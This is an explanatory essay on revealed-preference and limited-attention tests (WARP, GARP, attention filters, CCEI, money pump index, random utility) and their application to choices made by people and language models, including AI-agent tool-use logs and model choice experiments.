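Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. The agent has three tools, for editing files, running tests and asking a human. A log records every tool call, and an observer wants to know whether the agent prefers to edit a file directly or ask first.

Suppose an agent edits a file instead of asking its supervisor. If the tool for asking was working, an agent that maximizes a preference ranks the edit at least as high as asking. This holds even if the agent had other options that the observer did not list, such as writing a script or ending the task. But if the tool was down, the observer can't infer from the edit how the agent ranks the two. An observer who took the list of options from the agent's settings would not notice the outage and might wrongly conclude that the agent avoids supervision. The observer should list only the tools known to have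 been working at that step.

When a step contains no tool call, the agent may have waited, replied in text, or stopped work. If the log does not show which, the observer should not treat "no call" as a single option.

One tool name may also cover very different actions. The agent might edit without asking on one step and ask instead of editing on another. This looks inconsistent if "edit" is a single option and there are no ties. But the first edit may have corrected a spelling mistake, while the second would have deleted customer records. The observer can avoid this error by treating the file and the proposed change as part of the option, though fewer steps will then share options.

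An agent's choices may also depend on the time left for the task. If the log omits this, an agent with a consistent goal may appear to contradict itself. When the time left is logged, the observer can limit comparisons to steps with the same amount of it. Otherwise, the observer has to assume separability, which here means that the time left does not affect how the agent ranks its actions. That assumption would be wrong for an agent that asks a human only when it has time to wait for an answer.

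## Options the agent ignores or misreads

Even an accurate menu does not show which options the agent considered. Someone using a search engine may read only the first page of results and pick y, although they would have preferred x, which was on the second page. An observer with the full list would wrongly conclude that this person likes y at least as much as x.

An overlooked option affects the tests in the same way as a wrongly listed one, because the agent in effect chose from a shorter menu than the recorded one. But with overlooked options, the observer can't solve the problem by leaving out every doubtful option. The agent may have overlooked everything it did not pick, so there would be nothing left to compare with its choice.

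Suppose the agent has a strict ranking and picks the best option in its consideration set Γ(A), the set of options it notices on menu A. If Γ(A) can be any part of the menu, every record fits every ranking and so passes the test, because the observer can always suppose that the agent noticed only the option it picked. To learn anything, the observer has to assume something about how the consideration set changes from one menu to another.

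### Attention filters

In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) assume that removing an option the agent has not noticed does not change what it notices. If Γ(A) is the set of options the agent notices in menu A, then Γ(A∖{z}) = Γ(A) whenever z is in A but not in Γ(A). They call a Γ with this property an *attention filter*.

For many ways of narrowing down a menu, removing an option the agent didn't consider doesn't change which options they do consider. If a buyer considers only the three cheapest suppliers, removing a more expensive one leaves the same three. The property also holds for someone who has no idea that they missed anything, and for someone who works out in advance which options are worth the effort of inspecting. It can fail for a shopper who skims long lists but reads short ones carefully, because removing an item they overlooked may shorten the list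 enough for them to notice more.

With an attention filter, if removing z changes the agent's pick, the agent must have noticed z. Since it picked another option when z was available, it ranks that option above z.

Suppose an agent picks x from {x,y,z} and y from {x,y}. If it noticed everything and had no ties, these picks would contradict each other. With an attention filter, they show that the agent noticed z on the longer menu and ranks x above z. They show nothing about x and y, because either ranking of the two can explain both picks:

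| Ranking, best first | Noticed on {x,y,z} | Noticed on {x,y} |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x, y and z | y |
| y, x, z | x and z | x and y |

Marketing researchers call this pattern the attraction effect. Adding a decoy, z, which few people want, leads customers to switch from y to x. Here the decoy changes only what customers notice, and their ranking of the options stays the same, whereas many other explanations involve a change in what customers want.

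In an example from Masatlioglu and colleagues, comparisons from several menus together show that a customer prefers x to y, even though the customer never picks x when y is available. The customer visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which holds two products. The shop always puts y and z there when it has them. It never puts x in the same aisle as y, because both come in big boxes, and it puts t in the first aisle only if there is space left after placing everything else.

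When all four products (t, x, y and z) are in stock, the first aisle holds y and z, and the customer picks z. When y sells out, x takes its place and the customer picks x. When z sells out too, t joins x and the customer picks t. Removing y changed the pick from z to x, so the customer ranks z above y. Removing z changed the pick from x to t, so the customer ranks x above z. The customer therefore ranks x above y, but an observer who compared how often the customer picked x and y when both were in stock would conclude that the customer ranks y above x.

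Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, if the record covers every menu, the choices fit some strict ranking and attention filter exactly when the comparisons obtained in this way contain no cycle. They also prove that chains of these comparisons give everything that can be learned about the ranking from the record.

Choices that form a three-pair cycle can now pass the test. Suppose the agent picks x from {x,y}, y from {y,z}, z from {x,z}, and x from all three. Removing y from the full menu changes the pick from x to z, so the agent ranks x above y. The choices imply no other rankings, so there is no cycle. For example, the agent may rank x first, y second and z third, but overlook x when the menu is {x,z}.

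Other choices still fail. Suppose the agent that picked x from {x,y,z} and y from {x,y} also picks z from {w,x,z} and w from {w,z}. The first two picks put x above z. But removing x from {w,x,z} changes the pick from z to w, which puts z above x, so no single ranking fits all four picks.

### Menus the observer never offered

When a record omits some menus, checking the attention filter only on the menus it includes is not enough. De Clippel and Rozen warn that a record can satisfy the theory's conditions on every observed menu even though no complete pattern of behaviour under the theory would produce it.

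The three-pair cycle illustrates the problem. Suppose a theory assumes that an agent picks an option that nothing else on the menu beats, and that options can beat each other in a circle. This theory explains the choice from each pair. But it also requires a choice from {x,y,z}, where every option loses to another, so it cannot explain the record.

Ordinary maximization does not have this problem, because a ranking that explains the observed choices also determines a best option on every other menu. Limited attention does have it, as this record from de Clippel and Rozen shows:

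| Menu | Pick |
|---|---|
| {a,e} | e |
| {a,d,e} | a |
| {e,f} | f |
| {b,e,f} | e |
| {a,b,d} | d |
| {b,d,e} | b |

Suppose the agent ranks the options a, d, e, b, f from best to worst, and on each menu notices only the option it picks and any lower-ranked options. This explains all six picks, and no two of the six menus violate the attention filter condition.

The agent's other choices imply that it would pick d from {b,d}, which the observer never offered. Removing d from {a,d,e} changes the pick from a to e, so the agent ranks a above d. It must therefore have overlooked a when it picked d from {a,b,d}, and removing an overlooked option does not change the pick.

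Similarly, removing b from {b,e,f} changes the pick from e to f, so the agent ranks e above b. It must have overlooked e when it picked b from {b,d,e}, which means it would pick b from {b,d}. It can't pick both b and d from that set, so no ranking and attention filter can explain the record.

The remedy is to ask whether the observed choices can be extended to every menu without violating the theory. For limited attention, de Clippel and Rozen turn this into a condition on the observed choices alone. Take any two observed menus S and T that together violate WARP, so that the picks differ and both were available each time. At least one of these statements must then be true:

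- The agent ranks its pick from S above some option that is on S but not on T.
- The agent ranks its pick from T above some option that is on T but not on S.

If the agent had noticed none of the options that are only on S or only on T, its consideration set on each menu would be the same as on their overlap, and it would have picked the same option from both. Its picks differ, so it must have noticed at least one of these options and picked something better. De Clippel and Rozen prove that the record fits limited attention exactly when some strict ranking satisfies this condition for all such pairs of menus.

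In the example, the choices from {a,e} and {a,d,e} imply that a ranks above d, and those from {e,f} and {b,e,f} imply that e ranks above b. The choices from {a,b,d} and {b,d,e} imply that either d ranks above a or b ranks above e. Both contradict the earlier rankings, so the record fails the test.

de Clippel and Rozen (2012), in *Bounded Rationality and Limited Datasets*, an earlier version of their paper, work through the same record with different labels and also ask what happens without the choice from {b,e,f}. The record then passes, and every ranking that fits it puts a above both d and e, and b above e. Looking only for cases where removing one option changed the pick would reveal just the first of these, a above d. The theory also makes a prediction: if the observer now offers {b,e,f}, the agent will pick b or f, but not e.

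Because the condition consists of either-or statements, testing it is NP-hard in general. It becomes easy if the record includes the choice from the overlap of every two menus that violate WARP. Each statement then requires only that a pick rank above at least one option in a known set, so the observer can build the ranking from the bottom up. In the example, the record lacks the choices from three such overlaps, {a,d}, {b,d} and {b,e}. Adding just the choice from {b,d} would have exposed the contradiction, whichever option the agent picked.

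### An AI adviser that misreads the menu

An agent may also choose something that was never on the menu because it misunderstood the request. In an example from *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026), a user asks an AI system for the most interesting paper on political polarization in the economics literature. The system interprets "economics literature" more broadly than the user does and recommends a paper from a political science journal.

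Kops and Tsakas suppose that the adviser has a strict ranking of options but applies it to its own understanding of the menu. An *interpretation operator* I assigns to each menu S a nonempty set of options I(S), and the adviser recommends the highest-ranked option in that set. Unlike a consideration set, I(S) may include options not on the menu.

They assume that I is *monotone*, meaning that if T contains all of S, then I(T) contains all of I(S). For example, an adviser may misunderstand both "economics" and "social science", but if it counts something as economics, it must also count it as social science.

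Suppose the adviser recommends y from one menu and x from a larger menu that contains the first. It must have considered y on the smaller menu, so by monotonicity it considered y on the larger one too. Since it recommended x there, it ranks x above y.

The *No Shifted Cycles* axiom rules out cycles in these comparisons. A cycle is a list of two or more different options x₁, x₂, …, xₙ in which the adviser recommends each option from some menu and the next option from a larger menu containing that menu, with x₁ following xₙ. Kops and Tsakas prove that, when the record covers every menu, the axiom holds exactly when some strict ranking and monotone interpretation explain the recommendations.

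Their proof constructs the interpretation I by letting I(T) contain the option the adviser recommended from T and every option it recommended from a smaller menu within T. This I is monotone, and the comparisons rank the recommendation from T above everything else in I(T). If the comparisons have no cycles, they extend to a strict ranking.

The axiom is also an exact test when records are incomplete. The observer only has to add the lowest-ranked option to every I(T), so that none is empty. The ranking and interpretation then give a recommendation for every menu, including menus the observer never offered.

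A record of choices that passes the test may reveal only part of the agent's ranking. Suppose an adviser recommends x whenever x is on the menu and y from every other menu, even {z}. These recommendations show only that x ranks above y, so z could rank anywhere. A user who ranks x first, y second and z third would get their favourite available option from every menu except {z}. But the adviser may rank z first and have failed to recognize it. If further training then taught it to read menus correctly, it would start recommending z whenever z was available. Kops and Tsakas note more generally that an adviser's recommendations can match a user's preferences even if its own ranking does not.

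The stronger assumption of *double monotonicity* removes this uncertainty by adding the converse requirement that if I(T) contains everything in I(S), then T contains everything in S. The adviser's only possible mistake is then to swap the options' labels. If we start with a one-option menu and add the other options one at a time, the interpretation has to grow at every step, but it can never contain more options than exist. It must therefore start with one option and gain exactly one each time.

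In Kops and Tsakas's three-option example, the adviser ranks x first, y second and z third, but reads x as y, y as z, and z as x:

| Menu | Menu as the adviser reads it | Recommendation | On the actual menu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x} | {y} | y | No |
| {y} | {z} | z | No |
| {z} | {x} | x | No |
| {x,y} | {y,z} | y | Yes |
| {y,z} | {x,z} | x | No |
| {x,z} | {x,y} | x | Yes |
| {x,y,z} | {x,y,z} | x | Yes |

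If the observer assumes double monotonicity, they can use the one-option menus to work out how the adviser has swapped the labels, and then translate the other menus. The adviser read {x,z} as {x,y} and recommended x, so it ranks x above y. It read {x,y} as {y,z} and recommended y, so it ranks y above z. The translated record satisfies WARP. An observer who took the menus at face value would see the adviser recommend y from {x,y} but x from {x,y,z}, and might conclude that it had no stable ranking.

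This adviser is consistent but not *grounded*, since it sometimes recommends options that are not on the menu. Testing for groundedness alone is little help, because the adviser may have considered only what it recommended. Any record in which every recommendation is on the menu therefore passes this test, and we can't infer anything about the adviser's ranking from it.

An adviser that satisfies both groundedness and ordinary monotonicity reads every menu correctly. Because it is grounded, it can read {x} only as {x}, so by monotonicity it considers x on every menu that includes x. WARP is therefore again the right test, provided the observer also checks that each recommendation is on the menu. Without that check, an adviser that recommended x from every menu, even {y}, would satisfy WARP as Kops and Tsakas state it.

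Kops and Tsakas consider monotonicity the least that training should achieve, but their paper is theoretical and does not test whether real systems satisfy it. Monotonicity probably fails for long menus. If an adviser reads only the first ten search results, adding a result near the top pushes another out of view, which violates monotonicity. The same adviser could still have an attention filter.

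### What it costs to allow for inattention

Different assumptions about attention can lead to opposite conclusions from the same choices. Juan Lleras and colleagues proposed a *competition filter*, in which an agent who notices an option on one menu also notices it on any shorter menu that includes it. For example, a shopper who spots a product on a crowded shelf would also spot it on an emptier one. The table shows what follows when an agent picks x from {x,y,z} and y from {x,y}.

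| Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The agent notices everything and has no ties | The picks contradict each other |
| The agent may overlook anything | None |
| Attention filter | x above z |
| Competition filter | y above x |
| Both filters | y above x, and x above z |
| Monotone interpretation | x above y |

An observer cannot tell from the choices alone which assumption is right. One who assumes a competition filter will conclude that the agent prefers y to x, while one who assumes a monotone interpretation will conclude the reverse.

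Weaker assumptions also make it harder for a record of choices to fail the test. In *On observable restrictions of choice models*, Inoue simulated records by picking one option at random from each of 20 menus, which each held two to eight of ten options, and checked how many of the records each theory could explain.

| Theory | Random records that passed |
|---|---|
| Strict ranking, everything noticed | 0% |
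| Strict ranking with both filters | 4% |
| Strict ranking with a competition filter | 63% |
| Strict ranking with an attention filter | 99.3% |

Random choices nearly always pass the attention-filter test on such a record, so we learn almost nothing when an agent passes it. Either filter alone explains most random records, but requiring both rules out nearly all of them.

The attention filter is much more restrictive when the observer sees every menu. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *Bounded rationality is rare*, counted the possible patterns of choice from all menus of four options, treating patterns as the same if they differ only in the options' names. Of 864 patterns, 324 fit an attention filter and one fits a strict ranking with full attention. The share that fits an attention filter tends to zero as the number of options grows, and with 16 options it is at most one in 100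 million.

Sixteen options make 65,519 menus of two or more, far more than anyone could test. Ten options make 1,013, of which Inoue's records covered only 20. The theory is hard to refute with so few menus because many of its tests compare what the agent picks with and without a particular option. An observer who can choose the menus should therefore include some that differ by a single option, as well as menus made up of the options that conflicting menus share.

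### Evidence of what the agent noticed

Independent evidence of attention can restore comparisons without a general rule. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest eye-tracking, brain imaging and records of what people view online. Suppose eye-tracking shows that someone considered x before picking y from {x,y}. This person ranks y above x. If they also picked x from {x,y,z}, they must have overlooked y there. With an attention filter, x also ranks above z, so the eye-tracking evidence completes the ranking.

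It may also be reasonable to assume that the agent considers at least two options on every menu. The agent then considers both options on any two-option menu, so observing its choice from every pair reveals its whole ranking.

Evidence about which options the agent notices matters even when its choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). The same choices could come from an agent that considers every option and picks the best, or from one that notices only the option it picks. The standard tests rule out the second explanation by assuming full attention.

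For an AI adviser, some of this evidence may be easy to collect. One easy check is to offer a menu with only one option. If the adviser recommends anything else, it has misread the menu. Kops and Tsakas also note that I(S) could represent the result of a retrieval step, in which the system looks up material before answering. If the adviser can recommend only what it retrieves, it could not have considered any option missing from the log of that step. An option's presence in the log is weaker evidence that the adviser considered it, because the adviser may have retrieved it and then ignored it.

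## Noisy choices, near-misses and the power of a test

The tests so far return only a pass or a fail, and one contradiction is enough to fail. This is too blunt for an agent whose answers vary. Language models usually generate answers partly at random, so the same model may pick x in one run and y in the next. Suppose an agent has a strict ranking and picks the best option 99% of the time. Over 100 menus, the chance that it slips at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the menus overlap enough for a slip to cause a contradiction, this agent will often fail, just as one that picks at random would.

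Most people fail strict tests too. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses data from an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 portfolio choices at varying prices. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, the no-cycles condition for purchases.

A pass can be just as uninformative, because some sets of menus give an agent little or no chance to contradict itself. An observer therefore needs to know how serious a failure is and how likely one was in the first place.

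### Measuring how serious a failure is

The agent in the two-budget example bought (3,1) at prices (2,1) and (1,3) at prices (1,2). It spent 7 each time, when the other bundle would have cost 5.

The *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1973, is the most widely used measure. It asks how far the observer must shrink the budgets before the contradiction disappears. For a fraction e between 0 and 1, the observer counts xₜ as revealed preferred to xₛ only if

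pₜ·xₛ ≤ e pₜ·xₜ,

and as strictly revealed preferred only if the left side is smaller. The CCEI is the largest e for which GARP holds, or more exactly the upper limit of such values. In the example, the shrunken budget is 7e. It exceeds 5, the cost of the other bundle, until e falls to 5/7, so the CCEI is 5/7, or about 0.71.

In *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, Polisson and Quah (2024) explain what a CCEI value means. If the CCEI is 0.71, then under some continuous and strictly increasing utility function, the agent could never have saved much more than 29% of its spending without ending up worse off. Under every such function, there is at least one occasion on which the agent could have saved almost 29% this way.

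The *money pump index* measures how much money a trader could extract from the agent. Suppose a trader has the bundle (3,1) in stock. At prices (2,1), the trader sells it to the agent for 7 and buys (1,3) for 5. At prices (1,2), the trader sells (1,3) to the agent for 7 and buys (3,1) back for 5. The trader ends with the same stock and a gain of 4. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) divides this gain by the agent's total spending, which gives 4/14, or about 0.29.

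*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* describes the *Houtman–Maks index* as the size of the largest part of the record that fits a preference. Here it is one purchase out of two. The index doesn't need prices, so it also works for menus of separate options if the observer rules out ties. The agent that slips on one menu in a hundred would score about 99 out of 100, because dropping its slips leaves a consistent record. But the index counts all slips equally, however much money each one cost.

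The indices can disagree, as the second row of this table shows.

| Purchases | GARP | CCEI | Money pump index | Houtman–Maks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) at prices (2,1); (1,3) at prices (1,2) | Fails | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1 of 2 |
| (3,1) at prices (1,1); (1,3) at prices (1,2) | Fails | 1 | 0.18 | 1 of 2 |
| (3,1) at prices (1,1); (1,3) at prices (1,1) | Passes | 1 | 0 | 2 of 2 |

In the second row, both bundles cost 4 at prices (1,1), so the slightest shrinking of that budget breaks the cycle. The CCEI is therefore 1, even though the agent spent 7 at the later prices when (3,1) would have cost only 5. Echenique and colleagues point out that the CCEI depends only on the smallest gap in a cycle, whereas the money pump index adds up all the gaps. They construct three purchases with a CCEI of 1 and a money pump index arbitrarily close to 1.

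Echenique and colleagues also applied their index to two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households. Of these, 396 violated GARP at some point, but the violations were typically worth only about 6% of spending, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213. Errors in the recorded prices could have produced violations of that size, so they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. This result only weakly supports the hypothesis, because their test rejects too rarely and assumes that an extra dollar was always worth the same to a household.

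A household's violations also have to be combined into one score. With 26 periods, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: A Comment* (Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues, 2013) shows that the mean and median over all violations are computationally hard to find. The largest and smallest values are much easier to compute.

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) lets the trader rearrange the whole record at once, which sets a stricter standard than GARP. Suppose a consumer buys (1,1) at prices (1,1) and (2,2) at prices (2,2), spending 10 in total. Swapping the dates would have cut the total to 8, so the trader can gain 2. Yet these purchases satisfy GARP. Polisson and Quah give this example and suggest that the second purchase might have been for a feast. The trader's largest possible gain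 is the least the consumer could have overpaid if the aim was to maximize the sum of a single utility function over all the dates.

### Is the CCEI a degree of rationality?

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that the CCEI is hard to interpret, that it can disagree with other plausible measures, and that an agent with less stable preferences than another can get the higher score. He disputes two common readings of the index, that a higher CCEI is a sign of a more rational agent and that one minus the CCEI is the share of income the agent wasted.

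Suppose two shoppers, Ann and Ben, each spend 7 at prices (2,1) and again at prices (1,2). Ann at first cares only about the second good and later only about the first, so she buys (0,7) and then (7,0). Her tastes have reversed completely, but her CCEI is 1 because each bundle would have cost 14 on the other occasion. Ben's tastes change less, but his CCEI is lower, at 0.71. He spends six-sevenths of his money on the first good and later one-seventh, so he buys (3,1) and then (1,3).

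Polisson and Quah respond that the CCEI has a clear meaning as a measure of cost inefficiency. They are right that the statement about possible savings is exact, but it concerns the utility function that makes the agent look most efficient, which the agent may never have had. Ann's purchases fit the goal of getting as many units as possible, so her score of 1 is correct, but it doesn't measure how stable her tastes were. An observer can use the CCEI to judge how closely purchases fit some goal, but not to rank agents by how steadily they pursue one.

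There is also the problem in the second row of the table, where the CCEI is 1 although GARP fails. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proves a lemma that tells experimenters how to avoid it. With probability one, the CCEI equals 1 exactly when GARP holds, provided that:

- the experimenter draws each round's prices independently from a continuous distribution;
- income is fixed, or the experimenter draws it independently of the prices;
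- the agent's choice in each round depends only on that round's prices and income;
- the agent spends its whole budget.

The proof works because the problem requires an exact tie in cost. Under these conditions, the bundle from one round has no influence on the prices in another, so the chance that it costs exactly the other round's budget is zero. Every comparison in a cycle is then strict, meaning that the next bundle costs less than the amount spent. The CCEI cannot exceed the largest ratio of these two amounts in the cycle, so it is below 1.

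These conditions are easy to break by accident. Rounding prices to whole numbers makes exact ties possible. If a language model sees its earlier rounds in the same conversation, its choices may depend on earlier prices, so the experimenter should start a new conversation for each round.

The money pump index avoids the problem because it is positive whenever GARP fails, but Andrews notes that it can jump when a choice changes only slightly. In the second row of the table, suppose the agent had bought (3, 0.99) instead of (3,1) at prices (1,1). It would have spent 3.99, too little to afford (1,3), so GARP would have held. The money pump index would have dropped from 0.18 to 0, while the CCEI would have stayed at 1.

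### Could the agent have failed?

The *power* of a test is the chance that it rejects choices that did not come from maximizing a preference. There are many ways not to maximize, so the observer has to specify one. In the 1980s, Bronars proposed a consumer who picks a point on the budget line at random, with every point equally likely. The power is then the share of these random records that violate GARP.

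Some budgets give a test no power. Suppose a consumer spends 4 at prices (1,1) and later spends 8 at the same prices, so the budget lines never cross. The consumer could have afforded the first purchase again later, but could not have afforded the second purchase earlier. Failing the test requires a cycle, which needs comparisons in both directions, so no behaviour can fail. Real purchases often come close to this case because incomes grow from year to year while relative prices change little, as *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) explains in reviewing earlier work.

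A test can be weak even when the budgets cross. Suppose a consumer spends 7 at prices (2,1) and 7 at prices (1,2). A violation requires the consumer to spend at least two-thirds of the money on the more expensive good in both cases. If the consumer divides the money at random, the chance of this is 1/3 in each case, so the power of the test is only 1/9, or about 11%.

This also affects how to read a CCEI. With these two budgets, no behaviour can score below 0.5, and random spending scores 0.98 on average, so a score of 0.98 is no evidence of a goal. Mean scores from different experiments can be compared only if the researcher knows what random choices would score in each. In the portfolio experiment where 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP, the mean CCEI was 0.87. Aguiar and Kashaev also cite evidence that the index is highly sensitive to how researchers design the measurement.

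Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, address the same difficulty for pass rates. When data pass, it is hard to know whether the theory has succeeded or whether almost anything would have passed. They use a measure of predictive success that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991:

predictive success = share of agents who pass − share of random records that pass.

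If 95% of consumers pass the test with the two crossing budgets, and 89% of random records do too, predictive success is 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If 60% of consumers pass a harder test that only 1% of random records pass, predictive success is 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59. The second result is much better evidence for the theory, despite the lower pass rate. With parallel budgets, every consumer and every random record passes, so predictive success is zero.

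Uniformly random spending is a weak benchmark, since few real agents behave that way. Andreoni and colleagues instead draw the alternative choices from what people in the experiment chose on each budget. In *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, Hjertstrand (2019) has the consumer spend only a fraction of the budget at random and examines how the test's power changes with that fraction. For a language model, one might add an alternative that always takes the first option listed.

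The test has less power when menus are missing or ties are allowed. The table shows this effect for three options and an agent that picks an option at random from each recorded menu.

| Menus recorded | Possible patterns of picks | Patterns that fit | Random records that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| All three pairs | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| Two pairs and the full menu | 12 | 5 | 58% |
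| All three pairs and the full menu | 24 | 6 | 75% |
| The same four menus, ties allowed | 24 | 24 | 0% |

The full menu adds more power than the third pair does, because it overlaps with every other menu. The last row is zero because total indifference fits any record of single picks. An agent that is indifferent between all the options and breaks ties evenly behaves exactly like the random chooser in the benchmark.

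### Random utility as a standard for frequencies

When an observer can repeat each choice many times, choice frequencies provide better evidence than single picks. The usual standard for these frequencies is random utility, which also applied to population shares. For a single agent, it means that each run draws a strict ranking from the same probability distribution, whatever the menu. We write p(x,A) for the probability that the agent picks x from menu A.

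Random utility implies that adding an option z to a menu never makes the agent more likely to pick x:

p(x, A ∪ {z}) ≤ p(x, A).

Any ranking that puts x at the top of {x,y,z} also puts it at the top of {x,y}, so under random utility, adding z to the menu can't make x more likely to be chosen. An agent that picks x from {x,y} 40% of the time and from {x,y,z} 55% of the time therefore violates random utility. The attraction effect, in which a decoy draws customers to another product, can produce this pattern.

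Random utility allows mild cycles. Suppose an agent picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each 60% of the time. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of these three comparisons, so under random utility the three probabilities add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 1.8, which is allowed. At 80% each, they would add up to 2.4, and the agent would fail the test.

The standard is lenient in another way. An agent that picks every option on a menu equally often satisfies random utility, because it behaves as if all rankings were equally likely. So passing the test does not show that the agent has a stable goal, or even that it cares about the options.

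Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, asked two language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to choose from menus drawn from a set of 18 Apple Watches. The researchers used every menu of two or three watches and a random 3% of the menus of each larger size, 8,807 menus in total. They put each menu to each model 2,000 times, shuffling the order of the watches every time, which produced about 17.6 million choices per model.

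The test finds the frequencies that satisfy random utility and lie closest to the observed ones. It then checks whether sampling variation could explain the distance between the two. For menus that the researchers did not offer, the test uses whatever frequencies give the best fit.

| Model | Distance from random utility | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.221 | 5.453 to 8.988 | 0.000 |
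| GPT-6 Luna | 13.390 | 11.942 to 14.836 | 0.000 |

Neither model's choices fit random utility. DeepSeek V4 Flash came closer, and the difference is significant at the 10% level. The distances from random utility combine deviations from thousands of menus, so they are useful for comparing models on the same menus but are hard to interpret alone. With so many repetitions, even a small departure from random utility would give a p-value near zero.

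The rejection shows that no fixed mix of strict rankings explains the choices across all the menus. The models may have weighed the watches differently depending on what else was on offer, or overlooked more of them on longer menus. Always taking the first watch listed could not explain the result, because the researchers shuffled the order, and a model that did this would have picked every watch equally often and passed the test.

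Having fewer options seems to weaken this test as well. Chang and colleagues also analysed a pilot experiment on choice overload with 25 options and got a p-value of 0.143 using all the menus of two or three options. When they repeated the test on 1,000 random subsets of 13 options, the median p-value rose to 0.423. Neither p-value would normally count as a rejection of random utility, but the evidence against it was stronger with all 25 options.

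### Errors and ties

An agent that switches between x and y may be indifferent between them, or may sometimes pick the worse one by mistake. Andreoni and colleagues combine recording errors, mistakes in optimizing and changes of taste into a single noise term, so we cannot tell from the variation alone what caused it.

Prices help distinguish ties from mistakes, because breaking a tie loses no money, while a mistake usually causes a measurable loss. For example, the consumer in the last row of the first table buys (3,1) once and (1,3) once at the same prices, and has a CCEI of 1 and a money pump index of 0. But a small loss is not necessarily a mistake. In *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, Dziewulski proves that the CCEI is equivalent to a measure of how different two options must be before the consumer can tell them apart. On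 this reading, a consumer with a CCEI of 0.95 chooses carefully but cannot perceive small differences.

Without prices, the observer can compare both options with a third. Suppose an agent picks x and y equally often from {x,y}. If it is indifferent between them, it should pick each over z equally often. If it picks x over z 90% of the time but y over z only 60% of the time, indifference is a poor explanation. The small-improvement test can also help. If y is made slightly better, an indifferent agent should pick it nearly every time, while an agent that clearly prefers x but makes occasional mistakes should choose almost as before. The result is harder to interpret if x and y are nearly equal in value and the agent makes more mistakes when options are close, because the frequencies then shift only gradually.

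Indifference also makes a failure of random utility harder to interpret. An agent that breaks ties evenly satisfies random utility, but an indifferent agent may break them unevenly. If it favoured x over y on short menus and y over x on long ones, it could violate random utility while always picking a best option. The watch experiment therefore does not prove that either model ever picked a watch it ranked below another on the menu.

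Making a language model always give its most likely response removes the variation between runs but not the ambiguity, because a model that would otherwise pick the better option 60% of the time will look as reliable as one that would pick it every time.

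## What the tests have found in language models

Language models choose consistently when one option is clearly better than the other. When two options are close, their order often decides the choice, and rewording the question can change which goal fits the answers best. The experiments below record one pick per menu, so none reveals a whole choice set. Most treat the unpicked option as worse, which rules out ties.

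### Early results

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, on the kind of budget decisions economists use in experiments with people. In each run, the model made 25 decisions, each time dividing 100 points between two goods at randomly drawn prices. The two goods were either two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for the model and money for someone else, or meat and tomatoes. With 100 runs for each of these four pairs, the model made 10,000 decisions.

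The researchers used GARP, so they did not treat the purchases as exhaustive. For each pair of goods, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs had no violation. The model also scored higher than people who faced the same tasks, drawn from a sample of 347 Americans. A simple rule of always spending half the points on each good would also pass, because it maximizes the product of the two quantities.

Chen and colleagues originally gave the model prices in the form "1 point = X units". When they wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, the model's choices became significantly less consistent, even though the budgets were the same.

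Consistency also fell when the model had to choose from 11 listed bundles on the budget line, but the test may explain part of the drop. GARP treats every affordable bundle as available. Suppose both goods cost 1 point, and the list includes (40,60) and (50,50) but nothing between them. If the model picks (40,60), GARP counts this as evidence that it prefers (40,60) to (44,54), which costs only 98 points. But (44,54) was not on the list, and a consistent agent might have preferred it to every bundle that was.

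Chen and colleagues also assigned the model roles, such as a woman, a man, a young child, an elderly person, or someone with an elementary school or college education, but its consistency hardly changed. The roles could still have affected its preferences, because the researchers tested each run separately, with a single role throughout. Andrews recommends the same approach for using such tests in training. Pooling choices from different roles could produce violations even if the model followed a consistent goal in each one.

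Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. According to a summary by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) in *AI Revealed Preferences*, more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. These were stated preferences, since the models never faced the outcomes they chose.

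### One-word choices between portfolios

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used these probabilities to measure preferences. They described two investment portfolios, labelled A and B, and made the model answer with a single token.

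The researchers tested 12 models. They read the logits directly from seven open-weight models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. For the other five, proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly estimated choice probabilities from repeated answers. The menus came from 170 portfolios, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations, a measure of risk, from 10% to 55%.

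The option with the higher probability counted as strictly better, so a tie required exactly equal probabilities. The researchers also presented each menu in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels any constant advantage of being listed first. They scored six properties from 0 to 1:

| Property | What the model must do | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
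| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for every model |
| Continuity | Change its choice somewhere along a path from a worse portfolio to a better one | 1.000 for every model |
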